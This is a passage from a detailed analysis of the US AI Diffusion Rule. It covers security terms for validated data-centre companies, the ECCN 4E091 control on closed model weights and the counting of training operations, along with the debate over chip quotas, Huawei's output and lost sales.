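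Paragraph 15 dealt with theft over the network. The company had to follow American government guidance on securing AI systems, log how people used them, and keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to limit the output rate of every interface that gave access to the weights, even indirectly, to what the interface needed for its proper purpose.

If the permitted data rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only a narrow, well-defined service, such as answering queries. For weights that fill one terabyte, that rate is a steady 63 kilobytes per second, far less than an ordinary home connection can carry. A file-transfer link to the machine that stored the weights would not have been allowed at that speed or above. A query service could have sent data faster, but the company would have had to review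 it and secure it against attempts to reconstruct the model.

These terms guarded against theft but did not restrict a developer's choice to publish. The supplement ends by exempting the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" from all its provisions.

### Customers and reports

An approved company had to make sure nobody used its chips for purposes prohibited by the EAR, for Tier 3 military or intelligence bodies, or for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. It could not pass chips to Tier 3 companies, or to anyone who worked for a Tier 3 government or a blacklisted organisation. It also could not freely resell chips elsewhere, because the approval covered only its own authorised sites.

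Customer checks were stricter for NVEUs than for UVEUs. A company applying for NVEU status had to list the data centre's current and potential customers, unless the law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it, and had to send BIS a new list every six months. UVEUs had no such duty, although they also had to investigate their users.

NVEU applicants also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the approved country. The regulation suggests using ping times, which measure how long a machine takes to reply to a nearby secure server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the machine is at most 150 kilometres from the server. A slow reply does not prove that the machine is farther away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

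An approved company had to report to BIS four times a year. By 15 January and 15 July, it reported which chips it held and when it had received them. By 1 February and 1 August, it reported the whole group's chips by facility, including any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. BIS needed the February and August reports to check the UVEU percentages, which depend on all the chips a company owns. The company also had to keep its records for five years and notify BIS whenever it failed to meet a condition.

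### Inspection and revocation

BIS could request records and inspect them on site, and the company had to cooperate with audits of its records and facilities. A company that refused could lose its status. The annual attestation gave BIS a source of information on security that was independent of the company's own reports.

If a company breached its conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide, refuse export licences, or impose other penalties under American law. Even without a breach, if the United States or the host country ended the arrangement between their governments, BIS could revoke the status of the NVEUs in that country and stop UVEUs from operating there.

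The End-User Review Committee decides which companies join or leave the VEU list. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the earlier data-centre programme. A company the committee turned down could still apply for ordinary licences.

The supplement's specific penalties would have cut off future supply, but none would have removed chips already running in a foreign data centre. They would therefore have most affected companies that still needed to buy more chips, which was probably most companies in such a fast-growing industry.

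### Applicants and approvals before May 2025

No applicant seems to have published what these conditions would cost or whether it could meet them. The closest evidence is the advice law firms gave their clients. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), Gibson Dunn advised companies on 30 January to start building the procedures they would need to qualify. The firm expected the new administration to share the concerns behind the rule. Its advice shows that it took the conditions seriously, but not that companies found them affordable.

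The supplement suggests that the burden would have fallen unevenly. A company with a FedRAMP High service had already been through the same kind of assessment, but a first-time applicant in Tier 2 would have needed to find a qualified assessor, remove any Chinese equipment the supplement prohibited, vet its staff, and possibly wait for its government to reach an agreement with Washington.

It is unclear whether BIS approved any company before it announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025. It had time to, since the rule had been in effect for four months and BIS aimed to decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days. The government's electronic export filing system gained codes for shipments to both kinds of company on 29 January, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), but this doesn't show that any shipments took place. BIS's public question-and-answer page named no approved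 company.

BIS would have added an approved company to supplement no. 7 to part 748, its public list of validated end users. A company could use its approval letter before BIS updated the list, so it could have been approved without yet appearing there.

Despite the decision not to enforce the rule, the promises in Supplement no. 10 were still in the regulations on 26 August 2026, according to *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the text on the private website CustomsMobile.

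## The control on closed model weights

The security terms for approved data-centre companies were partly meant to protect the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS also controlled those weights directly under the new ECCN 4E091, for all companies, approved or not. Chip quotas can limit who trains a powerful model, but they can't stop someone from copying an existing one.

BIS chose to control weights because controlling the other parts of a model would offer little protection. Developers often publish a model's architecture, or rivals can work it out. Producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, and anyone who obtains a copy skips that work. Someone with the weights can also more easily remove safeguards, such as the training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a biological weapon. BIS considered even one leak extremely dangerous, because a terrorist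 group with a copy would permanently have the model's full abilities and could share them with others.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The classification applied to the parameters of any AI model that took 10^26 or more operations to train, with some exclusions for published models. BIS defined parameters as any value learned during training. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, as they did for the most powerful chips. A separate anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea.

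BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because it thought a lower one would be useless. Developers already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, and foreign companies made comparable ones. BIS conceded that these smaller models had shown "concerning capabilities", but it reported that technical experts across the government expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

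BIS contradicted itself in the rule's introduction about how it would review applications involving these weights. It first announced a presumption of denial for all of them, but a page later it announced a presumption of approval for the Tier 1 countries. The regulation itself applies the presumption of denial only to recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside Tier 1, and it states no policy for the rest. The later statement is therefore probably the better guide.

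### Counting the operations

A developer had to count the operations in the main training run and in all later training, including fine-tuning. It did not have to count the work of collecting and preparing the data. The technical notes to 4E091 work through a simple case, a model with one layer that connects every input to every output:

- The model has N weights, one for each connection.
- To process one piece of data, it performs N multiply-accumulates. Each is a multiplication and an addition, so this makes 2N operations.
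- To work out how to adjust its weights afterwards, it performs another 2N multiply-accumulates, or 4N operations.
- Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations.

The same formula gives a rough figure for large language models, which process text in tokens (words or parts of words). A model with one trillion weights that uses all of them for every token would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. One with 400 billion weights would need about 42 trillion. Unlike TPP, the count does not depend on bit length, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers.

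The notes also cover distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one and can gain much of its ability with far less computing. Without a rule on this, a developer could have spent 10^26 operations on one model and then exported a distilled copy.

When more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, BIS required the developer to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. When several closed models supplied the data, only the one with the most training operations counted, and no operation counted twice.

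Suppose a lab trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then trains a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations, mostly on text generated by the large one. The small model's count includes the large model's training, so it is a little over 2.05 × 10^26. The small model therefore needs a licence, although its own training used only a twentieth of the threshold. If the lab had generated the text with a published model, it would have added only the operations used to generate the text, and the small model would almost certainly not have been controlled.

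### Published weights and models built on them

The control did not apply to weights that their developer had published, no matter how many operations the training took. BIS described this as consistent with its general practice, since the EAR do not control published technology, and also gave reasons specific to AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open-weight models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers used more computing power and partly because they kept their best algorithms secret. It also found that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Its examples of the benefits were independent groups studying model safety, small companies building translation tools, and governments examining the risks for themselves.

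These reasons depended on the facts of January 2025. If a developer had published a model far above the threshold a year later, BIS's first reason would no longer have held, and its second might not have either. But the exclusion had no expiry date or upper limit, so BIS would have needed a new rule to control such a model. BIS promised only to keep monitoring the risks, as the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had recommended in a July 2024 report.

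BIS extended the exclusion to models that other people built from published weights, because many users fine-tune them. The extra training could use up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the number that set the moving threshold described below, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation uses 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of 10^26.) A user who stayed within the limit could keep the resulting weights private and still export them freely. For example, a Malaysian bank could have downloaded a published model, trained it on its own records and sent the result to its branches without asking BIS.

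### A threshold that could only rise

BIS also excluded closed models that were no better than the best open-weight model, which anyone could download. It reasoned that nobody who wanted a powerful model for harmful purposes would bother to steal a weaker one.

The regulation expressed this idea as a number of training operations. BIS, the US AI Safety Institute or the Department of Energy would identify the most capable published model, based on a combination of widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. They would then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations were not controlled.

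Suppose the estimate came to 3 × 10^26. A lab could then export, without a licence, the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If researchers later published a technique that halved the number of operations needed, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10^26, because BIS specified that it should not fall with better algorithms. BIS wanted exporters to be certain that an uncontrolled model would stay uncontrolled.

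The estimate was based on published methods. If the developer of the open model had used a more efficient method and kept it secret, the estimate would have exceeded the number of operations actually used in training. That developer would therefore have raised the threshold further by publishing only its weights than by publishing its method as well.

In the rule's introduction, BIS described the exclusion more simply, as covering any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The two versions differ for a developer that used its computing power inefficiently. If the threshold was 3 × 10^26 operations and a developer used 5 × 10^26 to train a model weaker than the best open-weight one, the weights would have been exempt under the introduction's description but controlled under the regulation.

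A developer could classify its own model only by relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If neither existed, it had to ask BIS for a classification.

### American weights in Britain and Brazil

An American lab that kept its weights in Ohio was not exporting them, so the control on weights put no security conditions on the building where it stored them. If the lab copied the weights to its own servers in London, that was an export, and it needed either a license or License Exception AIA, the only exception available for weights.

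AIA had three conditions. The recipient, or its ultimate parent, had to be headquartered in Tier 1. The recipient had to be located outside Tier 3. It also had to store the weights in a facility that met the security terms for approved data centres in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10, even if BIS had not approved the facility.

The lab's servers in London and São Paulo would have qualified once each facility met those terms. AIA for chips also required a Tier 1 location, but for weights BIS relied on the nationality of the company and the security of the building.

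AIA also required less paperwork for weights than for chips, since the signed statement and the report on large buyers applied only to hardware. Under this exception, a lab could have placed copies of its most advanced model in ten countries without telling BIS, whereas a buyer of chips in any one of them might have had to file a statement. This is odd because BIS justified the rule partly by its need to see where controlled items were going, and it thought weights were easier to divert than chips.

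The lab's position would have been less clear if it had rented servers from a Brazilian company in São Paulo. BIS allowed exports to a recipient from Tier 1, but didn't explain whether a data-centre company counts as a recipient when it only stores the weights for a customer. If it does, the lab would have needed a licence, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. For approved companies, Supplement No. 10 settled the question by requiring a company from Tier 1 to own or operate any Tier 2 facility that held the weights.

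BIS's waiver for deemed exports let the lab's permanent employees work with the weights regardless of their nationality. It did not cover contractors on short projects.

### An Indian model trained on American chips

Suppose instead that an Indian developer, which is not an approved data-centre company, trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Mumbai. Because neither the developer nor the model is American, the weights would normally fall outside American export law.

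BIS made such weights subject to the EAR through a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l), in which it treated the data centre as the plant that made them. Two conditions had to hold:

- The weights fall under 4E091.
- A plant outside the United States produced them, and either the plant itself or a "major component" of it is an advanced chip or computer on a list of controlled items and subject to the EAR.

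BIS counted chips and servers as major components, so training on Nvidia's data-centre chips met the second condition. The rule applied to weights sent anywhere in the world. BIS also specified that a controlled foreign model would remain controlled after fine-tuning on uncontrolled chips.

Once the EAR applied, the Indian developer faced the same licence requirement as an American lab. It could not use AIA for itself because its headquarters were in Tier 2. The table shows how this would have affected its choices after training. In the second row, the German company stores the weights securely enough to meet AIA's terms.

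| What the Indian developer does with the weights | Licence from BIS |
|---|---|
| Keeps them on its own servers in Mumbai and sells answers to customers abroad | Not needed |
| Sends a copy to a German company in Germany | Not needed (License Exception AIA) |
| Sends a copy to its own subsidiary in Germany | Needed, presumption of denial |
| Sells a copy to a bank in Indonesia | Needed, presumption of denial |
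| Sells a copy to another company in India | Needed, presumption of denial |
| Publishes them for anyone to download | Not needed |

The developer could therefore have given its model to a German competitor more easily than to its own German office, because the office counted as Indian under the headquarters test.

BIS would have had few ways to notice an Indian company copying a file from one server to another. It could have threatened to refuse the company more chips, which would have been effective as long as the company had no other supplier. § 734.9(l) would have been hard to enforce against a developer that had all the chips it needed.

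### Training on rented computers

The Indian developer could also have trained the model in Texas on computing power rented from an American cloud company. The foreign direct product rule would not have applied, because weights produced in the United States are already subject to the EAR. The training would not have needed a licence, but downloading the weights to India would have been an ordinary export, which did.

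BIS was concerned that cloud companies would help with such exports without realising it. The EAR list "red flags", warning signs that should make a seller ask questions before going ahead. BIS added red flag 28, for cloud companies that help train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside Tier 1. BIS's introduction gave the example of a foreign company's American subsidiary, which might look like a domestic customer.

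BIS expected the cloud company to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one before exporting. BIS warned that the company could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation.

The new red flag did not forbid the rental. An American cloud company that had bought its chips in the United States and never applied for approved status had not made the promises about rentals required of approved companies and buyers under AIA. It could have trained the Indian developer's model in Texas after asking about the customer's plans. BIS encouraged providers to do more to find out where the weights would go, but did not require them to check the customer's answer in any particular way.

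### Selling answers without moving weights

Most customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The model runs on the provider's servers and returns text, code or images. These outputs are not weights, so 4E091 did not apply to them, and BIS stated that the rule placed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs.

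Hosted access suited BIS's aims because it let people abroad use a model without receiving its weights. A hospital in Kenya, for example, could use the most advanced American model while the weights stayed in a data center that met American standards. The developer could also keep its safeguards in place, study how people misused the model, and update the model in response. BIS wanted time to understand the risks of each new generation before its weights spread widely, and described this as diffusion in a "structured, staged manner".

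The distinction is weaker when customers use the answers to train their own model. A company abroad could distil a hosted American model from millions of its answers without receiving the weights. On paper, if the company had trained on American chips, the counting rule for distillation would have required it to add the American model's training operations to its own count. But it might not have known the number, because developers of closed models often don't disclose it.

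### Training compute as a measure of danger

BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for a model's abilities. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. It reported a consensus that more computing power brings better performance "given a fixed model architecture".

Much of the case against the threshold depends on that condition, because architectures and training methods change. As methods improve, a developer can match last year's 10^26 model with fewer operations, and the new model is just as dangerous but not controlled. BIS's moving threshold could not correct this because it only moved up. A developer could therefore have exported a closed model clearly better than any open one if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

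The count also leaves out the computing a model does each time someone uses it. Many models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so two models with the same training count can differ a good deal in what they can do. This omission matters somewhat less for a control on weights than it first appears, because a thief who steals a model that needs a lot of computing for each good answer also needs the chips to run it, and BIS was controlling those too. But the chips would not be much of an obstacle for a small group that wants one dangerous answer and can wait for it.

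Distillation was the weakness BIS tried hardest to fix, and the 10% rule covered the simple case of a developer distilling its own large model into a small one. But the rule counted only data the developer had not published, so a developer could have published the text its large model generated and left out the operations used to generate that text and to train the large model. The rule could also cover too much, because a distilled model small enough to run on a laptop would have been assigned all the operations used to train the large model, even if it performed worse than models anyone could download.

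BIS replied that developers know the figure in advance because they set a "compute budget", the number of operations they will use, before training begins. They can do this because they choose both inputs to the formula 6 × N × D, the size of the model and the amount of data. Benchmark scores exist only after training, and they vary with the tests and with how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities. A lab that knows it will pass 10^26 operations can decide beforehand where to train, where to store the weights and how to protect them. By the time a capability test gave a worrying result, copies of the weights might already be in several countries.

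This is a good argument for using computing power to decide which models deserve attention. It's a weaker argument for relying on computing power alone, because BIS could have added a test of models' abilities after training. BIS presented 10^26 as a reasonable proxy and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

The advance notice was also less complete than BIS suggested. A lab could be sure that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was free of control only if it did no further training on it. If it used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 10^25 for later updates, the updated model would have crossed the threshold, and the lab would have needed a licence or AIA for new copies of a model it had been storing freely abroad. Above 10^26, a lab could not know what it would need until the government had assessed the latest open-weight models.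 The exclusion therefore reintroduced the benchmarks that the fixed threshold had avoided, though they could only help developers.

### A reason to publish

The rule gave developers an incentive to publish their weights. The Indian developer in the table needed a licence to sell even one copy of its weights to an Indonesian bank, and BIS would probably have refused. It needed no licence to publish them. In principle, the same was true of a Chinese developer that used Nvidia chips, although it might have ignored American law. An American lab that wanted to sell a copy to the Indonesian bank could also avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights. BIS did not discuss this incentive in its explanation of the rule.

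BIS had some reason to leave published weights uncontrolled. It controlled closed weights in the hope of keeping them from the wrong people, which is impossible with weights that anyone can download. But publishing the weights would have done more than selling them to the bank to help the people BIS feared. A licence requirement that discouraged the sale but left publication unrestricted could therefore have led to the worse outcome.

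Most commercial developers would probably have had little incentive to publish their weights. They could sell access worldwide from their own servers without a licence, and publishing would have let competitors offer the same model at a lower price. Few companies in Tier 2 had enough chips to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Publishing would have been more attractive to developers that don't depend on selling access, because the licence requirement would have added to reasons they already had. A government that paid for a national model might want other countries to adopt it. A company that earns its money from hardware or cloud services might give the model away to attract customers. Some banks and ministries insist on running a model on their own machines, and a developer that wanted their business could have published the weights and charged for support.

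A Tier 2 company that wanted its own copy of a powerful model could rarely have obtained a closed one. Because the control excluded open-weight models, the company could have downloaded one of those instead and adapted it freely within the fine-tuning limit. This would have increased demand for open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

There is no direct evidence of how developers would have responded to the rule, because BIS never enforced it and no developer had to choose between applying for a licence and publishing its model weights.

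Publishing a model would also have affected other developers, because it could raise the threshold for control. If any company had released a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations would have become free of control, including those of American labs. This would have applied even if the company was in China and BIS had no say in the release. The release would also have raised the limit for private fine-tuning of published models to 10^26 operations, the original threshold for control.

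## Predicted effects, objections and replies

Oracle publicly attacked the Diffusion Rule more than three weeks before BIS issued it. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI deployments to China. By May 2025, chipmakers, cloud companies, think tanks and the AI developer Anthropic had joined the debate. They disagreed about how the quotas would affect Tier 2 buyers, America's partners, American sales and BIS itself, and about where companies would build their largest data centres without quotas.

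The quotas never took effect, so nobody could observe how buyers or governments would have responded. Later evidence is still relevant to some of the assumptions behind the forecasts, especially how many AI chips Huawei could make, and to the defenders' main warning about what would happen without the rule.

### How many planned data centres the quotas would have affected

Most of the forecasts depended on how much computing power companies planned to install in Tier 2. The most detailed estimate came from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose database tracks individual data centres and projects their capacity. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) used this database to estimate that purchases of AI chips would lead to more than 5 gigawatts of capacity in Tier 2 by 2027, measured as the electrical power available to the computers. Malaysia alone was set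 to add about 3 gigawatts within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

Patel and colleagues wrote that the quotas put only part of the 5 gigawatts at direct risk. American cloud companies planned some of these sites and could expect universal status, which exempted them from the country allocations.

By a rough calculation, the allocations were small beside these plans. Patel and colleagues estimated that one cluster of 20,000 GB200s, then Nvidia's newest chips, would cost about $1 billion and use up a country's entire allocation. Each GB200 draws 1.2 kilowatts, according to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so the chips would need 24 megawatts. Doubling that to cover the rest of the machines gives about 50 megawatts. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International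 Studies, projected that Malaysia would have 3.5 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2027, nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's best accelerators. Malaysia's allocation would have filled about 3% of that half. An approved national company's allowance for 2027 would have filled about 300 megawatts, so Malaysia would have needed about six such companies to fill that half.

The percentage limits on universal companies would have mattered much less. Patel and colleagues found that the major American cloud companies would keep well over half of their computing power in the United States for the next few years and were safely above the 75% minimum for Tier 1. Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would have taken it close to the 7% limit for a single country. Oracle was far over the limits. Harithas put Oracle's planned investment in Malaysia at $6.5 billion.

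Harithas took his capacity figures from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement between the two papers does not confirm them. The figures also include plans that developers might never have carried out. For example, Scala Data Centers proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" in Brazil at a cost of more than $90 billion. Harithas took the proposal seriously mainly because the site is next to an idle 3-gigawatt substation.

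Harithas also warned that the allocations would cover fewer chips as chips improved, falling from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, or 13,200 GB300s. The total computing power would have stayed the same, so a Tier 2 country would have fallen behind only relative to the leading developers, whose clusters were growing.

### Whether buyers would have turned to China

In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated Oracle's warning about China in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*. He wrote that Tier 2 customers now doubted they could buy enough American computing power and would look elsewhere. He called the rule a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and compared the danger to China's rise in 5G telecommunications. According to Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025),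 Smith also wrote that Beijing was already using the rule to argue that countries could not rely on the United States.

For this to happen, Chinese companies needed chips to spare. Neither Smith nor Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, gave figures for Chinese output, though Glueck thought the rule would probably give most of the world's AI chip market to Chinese competitors.

Defenders of the rule pointed to the limits of China's chip industry. Harithas cited a SemiAnalysis projection that China would produce 1.8 million Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American AI labs and cloud companies would deploy 14.3 million accelerators in the United States alone. The Ascend 910B performed at most 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. Of 263 AI models whose training hardware was known, only two were trained on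 Ascend chips. Anthropic added that only about 20% of the 910Bs produced were free of defects, a share that had not improved since 2020, and that Huawei's software lagged far behind Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues called the argument that China would gain influence abroad "incorrect".

However, comparing Huawei's output with American demand understates the threat. A Tier 2 country would have needed only enough Chinese chips to replace the American ones it could not get. At the speed Anthropic gives for the newer 910C, about 63,000 of them, or 3.5% of Huawei's output of 1.8 million chips, would have matched a country's whole allocation of American chips. Allowing for the weaker 910Bs in the total, Huawei might have doubled the supply of two countries by exporting a tenth of its output.

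China might not have exported that many, because its own developers were short of chips. Harithas expected China to put domestic needs first, at least in the near term, and thought the gap in quality might close later.

Evidence from the following year mostly supports him. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that SMIC, the Chinese contract manufacturer of Huawei's Ascend chips, still had poor yields and gave Ascend a relatively small share of its capacity. Huawei was preparing its own factories, which SemiAnalysis expected to add materially to Chinese output. A third-party summary, also titled *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), adds a forecast that Ascend output would fall sharply in the first half of 2026 for lack of high-bandwidth memory, unless the Chinese memory maker CXMT sped up production or smugglers brought in large quantities.

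Huawei's ability to export in 2026 is less certain. AI Central, a newsletter, reported that SMIC planned to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips that year, and that DeepSeek was running its V4 model on a new Huawei chip, the Ascend 950PR. More capacity at SMIC would not by itself fix a shortage of memory. The newsletter also reported that Beijing had steered Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers, and that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China as of April. If so, Huawei had more customers at home and less reason to sell abroad. None of these reports measures Huawei's exports directly. The quotas would also have run until the end of 2027, by which time Huawei's output might have grown considerably.

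Some critics also claimed that American controls drive China to build its own chip industry. Hyperdimensional's *Diffusion Confusion* replied that China had committed to this after the first measures against Huawei and ZTE in 2018 and 2019, and would not stop even if the United States sold it more chips.

Tier 2 countries could more easily have turned to Chinese models than to Chinese chips. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who leads work on computing power at the American research organisation RAND, expected Chinese models to equal American ones within the year, even though the United States owned far more computing power. Harithas thought the exemption for published weights would push Tier 2 countries towards Chinese models, because China was the largest contributor to open models.

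He also saw an obstacle to Tier 2 developers training the largest open models themselves. Most would have had to rent the chips, and because they could not have proved in advance that they would publish the model, a cloud company might have refused the job to avoid the risk. He thought they would more likely build smaller, more efficient models on top of Chinese ones. This forecast doesn't depend on Huawei's output, and it would have been hard to test even if the rule had taken effect, because developers had other reasons to use Chinese open models.

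### Partners in Tier 2 and the European single market

The Tier 2 list included Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, which Fortune (2025) described as close trading partners and allies. Harithas noted that Poland and the three Baltic states were not in Tier 1 despite strongly supporting American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and predicted that they would feel the slight "bitterly". He inferred that the US government wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own.

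Smith had been in Warsaw the week before with Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres, and he wrote that the leaders of partners like Poland were asking why they had been "relegated". He had a commercial reason to stress the complaint. Judging by Microsoft's figures, the limits would probably not have stopped this project, since $700 million is less than 1% of the $80 billion that the company planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year. The limit for one country was 7%, though it applied to chip power rather than spending. Smith named nine friends of the United States in Tier 2 but left out Malaysia, where Patel and colleagues thought Microsoft's plans came closest to the limit.

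The rule gave some European Union countries freer access to chips than others. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) argued that this fractured the single market. A German cloud company could have bought any number of chips for Frankfurt, while a Polish competitor would have needed a licence to install chips in the same city. European law generally lets both companies operate in either country on equal terms.

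Rhodium Group pointed out that even a country that earned a doubled allocation had no way to move up to Tier 1. Anthropic, which asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule, shared this criticism and proposed letting countries with good security and export controls change tiers. Harithas proposed a "Tier 2A" with larger allocations and faster approvals.

Defenders replied that the quotas would hardly have affected most Tier 2 countries, because few had planned large AI data centres. Harithas rejected this, distinguishing between telling a country that it was never going to win and telling it that it was "not allowed to try". Some Tier 2 countries were better off under the rule. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023, and the new rule let them place small orders without one. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which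 had faced no such requirement, were worse off.

Harithas predicted that the disappointed governments would drift slowly towards a "Third Way" rather than join China. Several of them would pool resources and develop modest chips of their own for particular industries, perhaps with RISC-V, a processor design standard that anyone may use. He conceded that AI chips of this kind were at an early stage. A drift over many years could not have been visible in the four months before BIS announced the rule's withdrawal.

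The sooner very powerful AI would arrive, the stronger the case for accepting diplomatic damage. Harithas allowed that alienating Tier 2 countries might be reasonable if such AI was two or three years away, and Patel and colleagues made the same point about the rule as a whole. Anthropic expected such systems as early as late 2026 or 2027 and wrote that the time for export controls was "now—not later".

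Analysts also misjudged what Washington would do. Harithas thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule, because it could use the quotas to bargain. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also expected the administration to keep it.

### Lost sales

Nvidia had the most to lose. Fortune reported on 13 January that it held more than 80% of the market for AI chips of its kind, and Fortune (2025) noted two days later that it earned more abroad than at home. On the day BIS announced the rule, Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" that would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025) reported that the trade groups for chipmakers and chipmaking equipment makers had already complained to President Biden in a letter.

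The quotas threatened only part of Nvidia's foreign revenue. China provided 17% of its total revenue, but the H20, the main chip Nvidia sold there, was weak enough to fall outside the quotas. Sales to allied buyers in Tier 1 could continue without limit. Nvidia also objected that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs, although BIS had exempted gaming cards in most of the world.

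Glueck's estimate was far more drastic. He wrote that the rule would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80%, but he gave no calculation and cited only a newspaper article. Harithas, using SemiAnalysis data, placed more than 75% of AI data-centre capacity in Tier 1. On that measure, American companies would have lost less than a quarter of the market even if all sales in Tier 2 had stopped. Glueck was also writing about a draft, and he expected, for example, country-wide caps on small orders, whereas the published exception set its limit per company.

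The actual loss would have depended on whether Nvidia could sell the same chips elsewhere. Anthropic argued that American labs were short of chips and that demand would exceed supply for years, which implies that other buyers would have bought the chips Tier 2 could not. On the ChinaTalk podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in the week of the rule's release, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis disagreed, saying that Western countries lacked the data-centre space to use all of them. In his written analysis, he expected total shipments to hold up fairly well as projects moved to Tier 1 or to American companies, but he still expected a large medium-term effect on Nvidia, mainly because the rule would reduce China's indirect access to its chips.

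Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, suggested on the same podcast that listeners watch what companies told their shareholders. Some had called export controls catastrophic in public and then told investors that the effect would be small. No affected company had yet warned its shareholders about the Diffusion Rule, though the rule was only days old. Heim wondered whether companies were protesting so loudly because a new administration might listen. Glueck did take his case to that administration. About two weeks after it took office, Glueck (2025) argued in *America Last* that the technology industry and Washington's China hawks wanted the same thing.

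Patel and colleagues called the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, because universal status would have given them an advantage over smaller and foreign rivals. Harithas described how this advantage could arise. Data-centre developers borrow heavily and need tenants quickly. A Malaysian owner waiting for approval as a national company would still have had to make loan payments on empty buildings, so it would probably have leased them to an American cloud company that already had universal status. The cloud company's customers there would then have been tied to its software and services.

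Microsoft nevertheless lobbied against the rule, according to press reports, and in February it asked the government to remove the quotas but keep the security conditions. This fits its interests fairly well, because the quotas threatened its plans in Malaysia and the security conditions would have been much easier for Microsoft to meet than for a new competitor. Glueck, whose company had been through the FedRAMP High process, called the process "not for the faint of heart" and warned that thousands of existing commercial data centres did not meet the standard. He denied that American cloud companies wanted protection from competitors.

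### Whether BIS could run the system

Glueck mocked the draft for its eight new acronyms and expected it to bind cloud companies to BIS permanently. Patel and colleagues, analysts who accepted the rule's purpose, raised more specific doubts. They noted that a company that kept buying chips while waiting for approval as a validated end user could use up its annual exemption, or its country's allocation, before learning that its application had failed. They also doubted that a developer could count the operations used to generate synthetic training data, as the control on weights required.

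Goodrich said that BIS had little enforcement capacity and no baseline showing where the world's data centres and chips were. He considered a worldwide licensing scheme the only way to get that information, since industry had shown little interest in building controls into the chips. He was unsure whether the Commerce Department could carry out a scheme that large.

Heim replied that the rule would reduce the work. Before the rule, an American company building a data centre in the Emirates needed a licence for each shipment. With universal status, one approval would cover most of the world, and BIS could spend its time on the largest projects. In January the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, likewise wrote that the rule let American companies keep investing in most of the world without case-by-case licensing. BIS's estimate of about 800 additional submissions also supports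 this view, although each application for approved status would have taken far longer to check than one for an ordinary licence.

By May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was comparing the rule with a possible replacement, country-by-country negotiation. It warned that the administration would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions without enough staff, and would then either give away valuable technology in lopsided deals or block exports by accident. Comparing the rule with its alternatives is a better test than asking whether BIS could administer it perfectly, since every alternative except free export also needed administrators.

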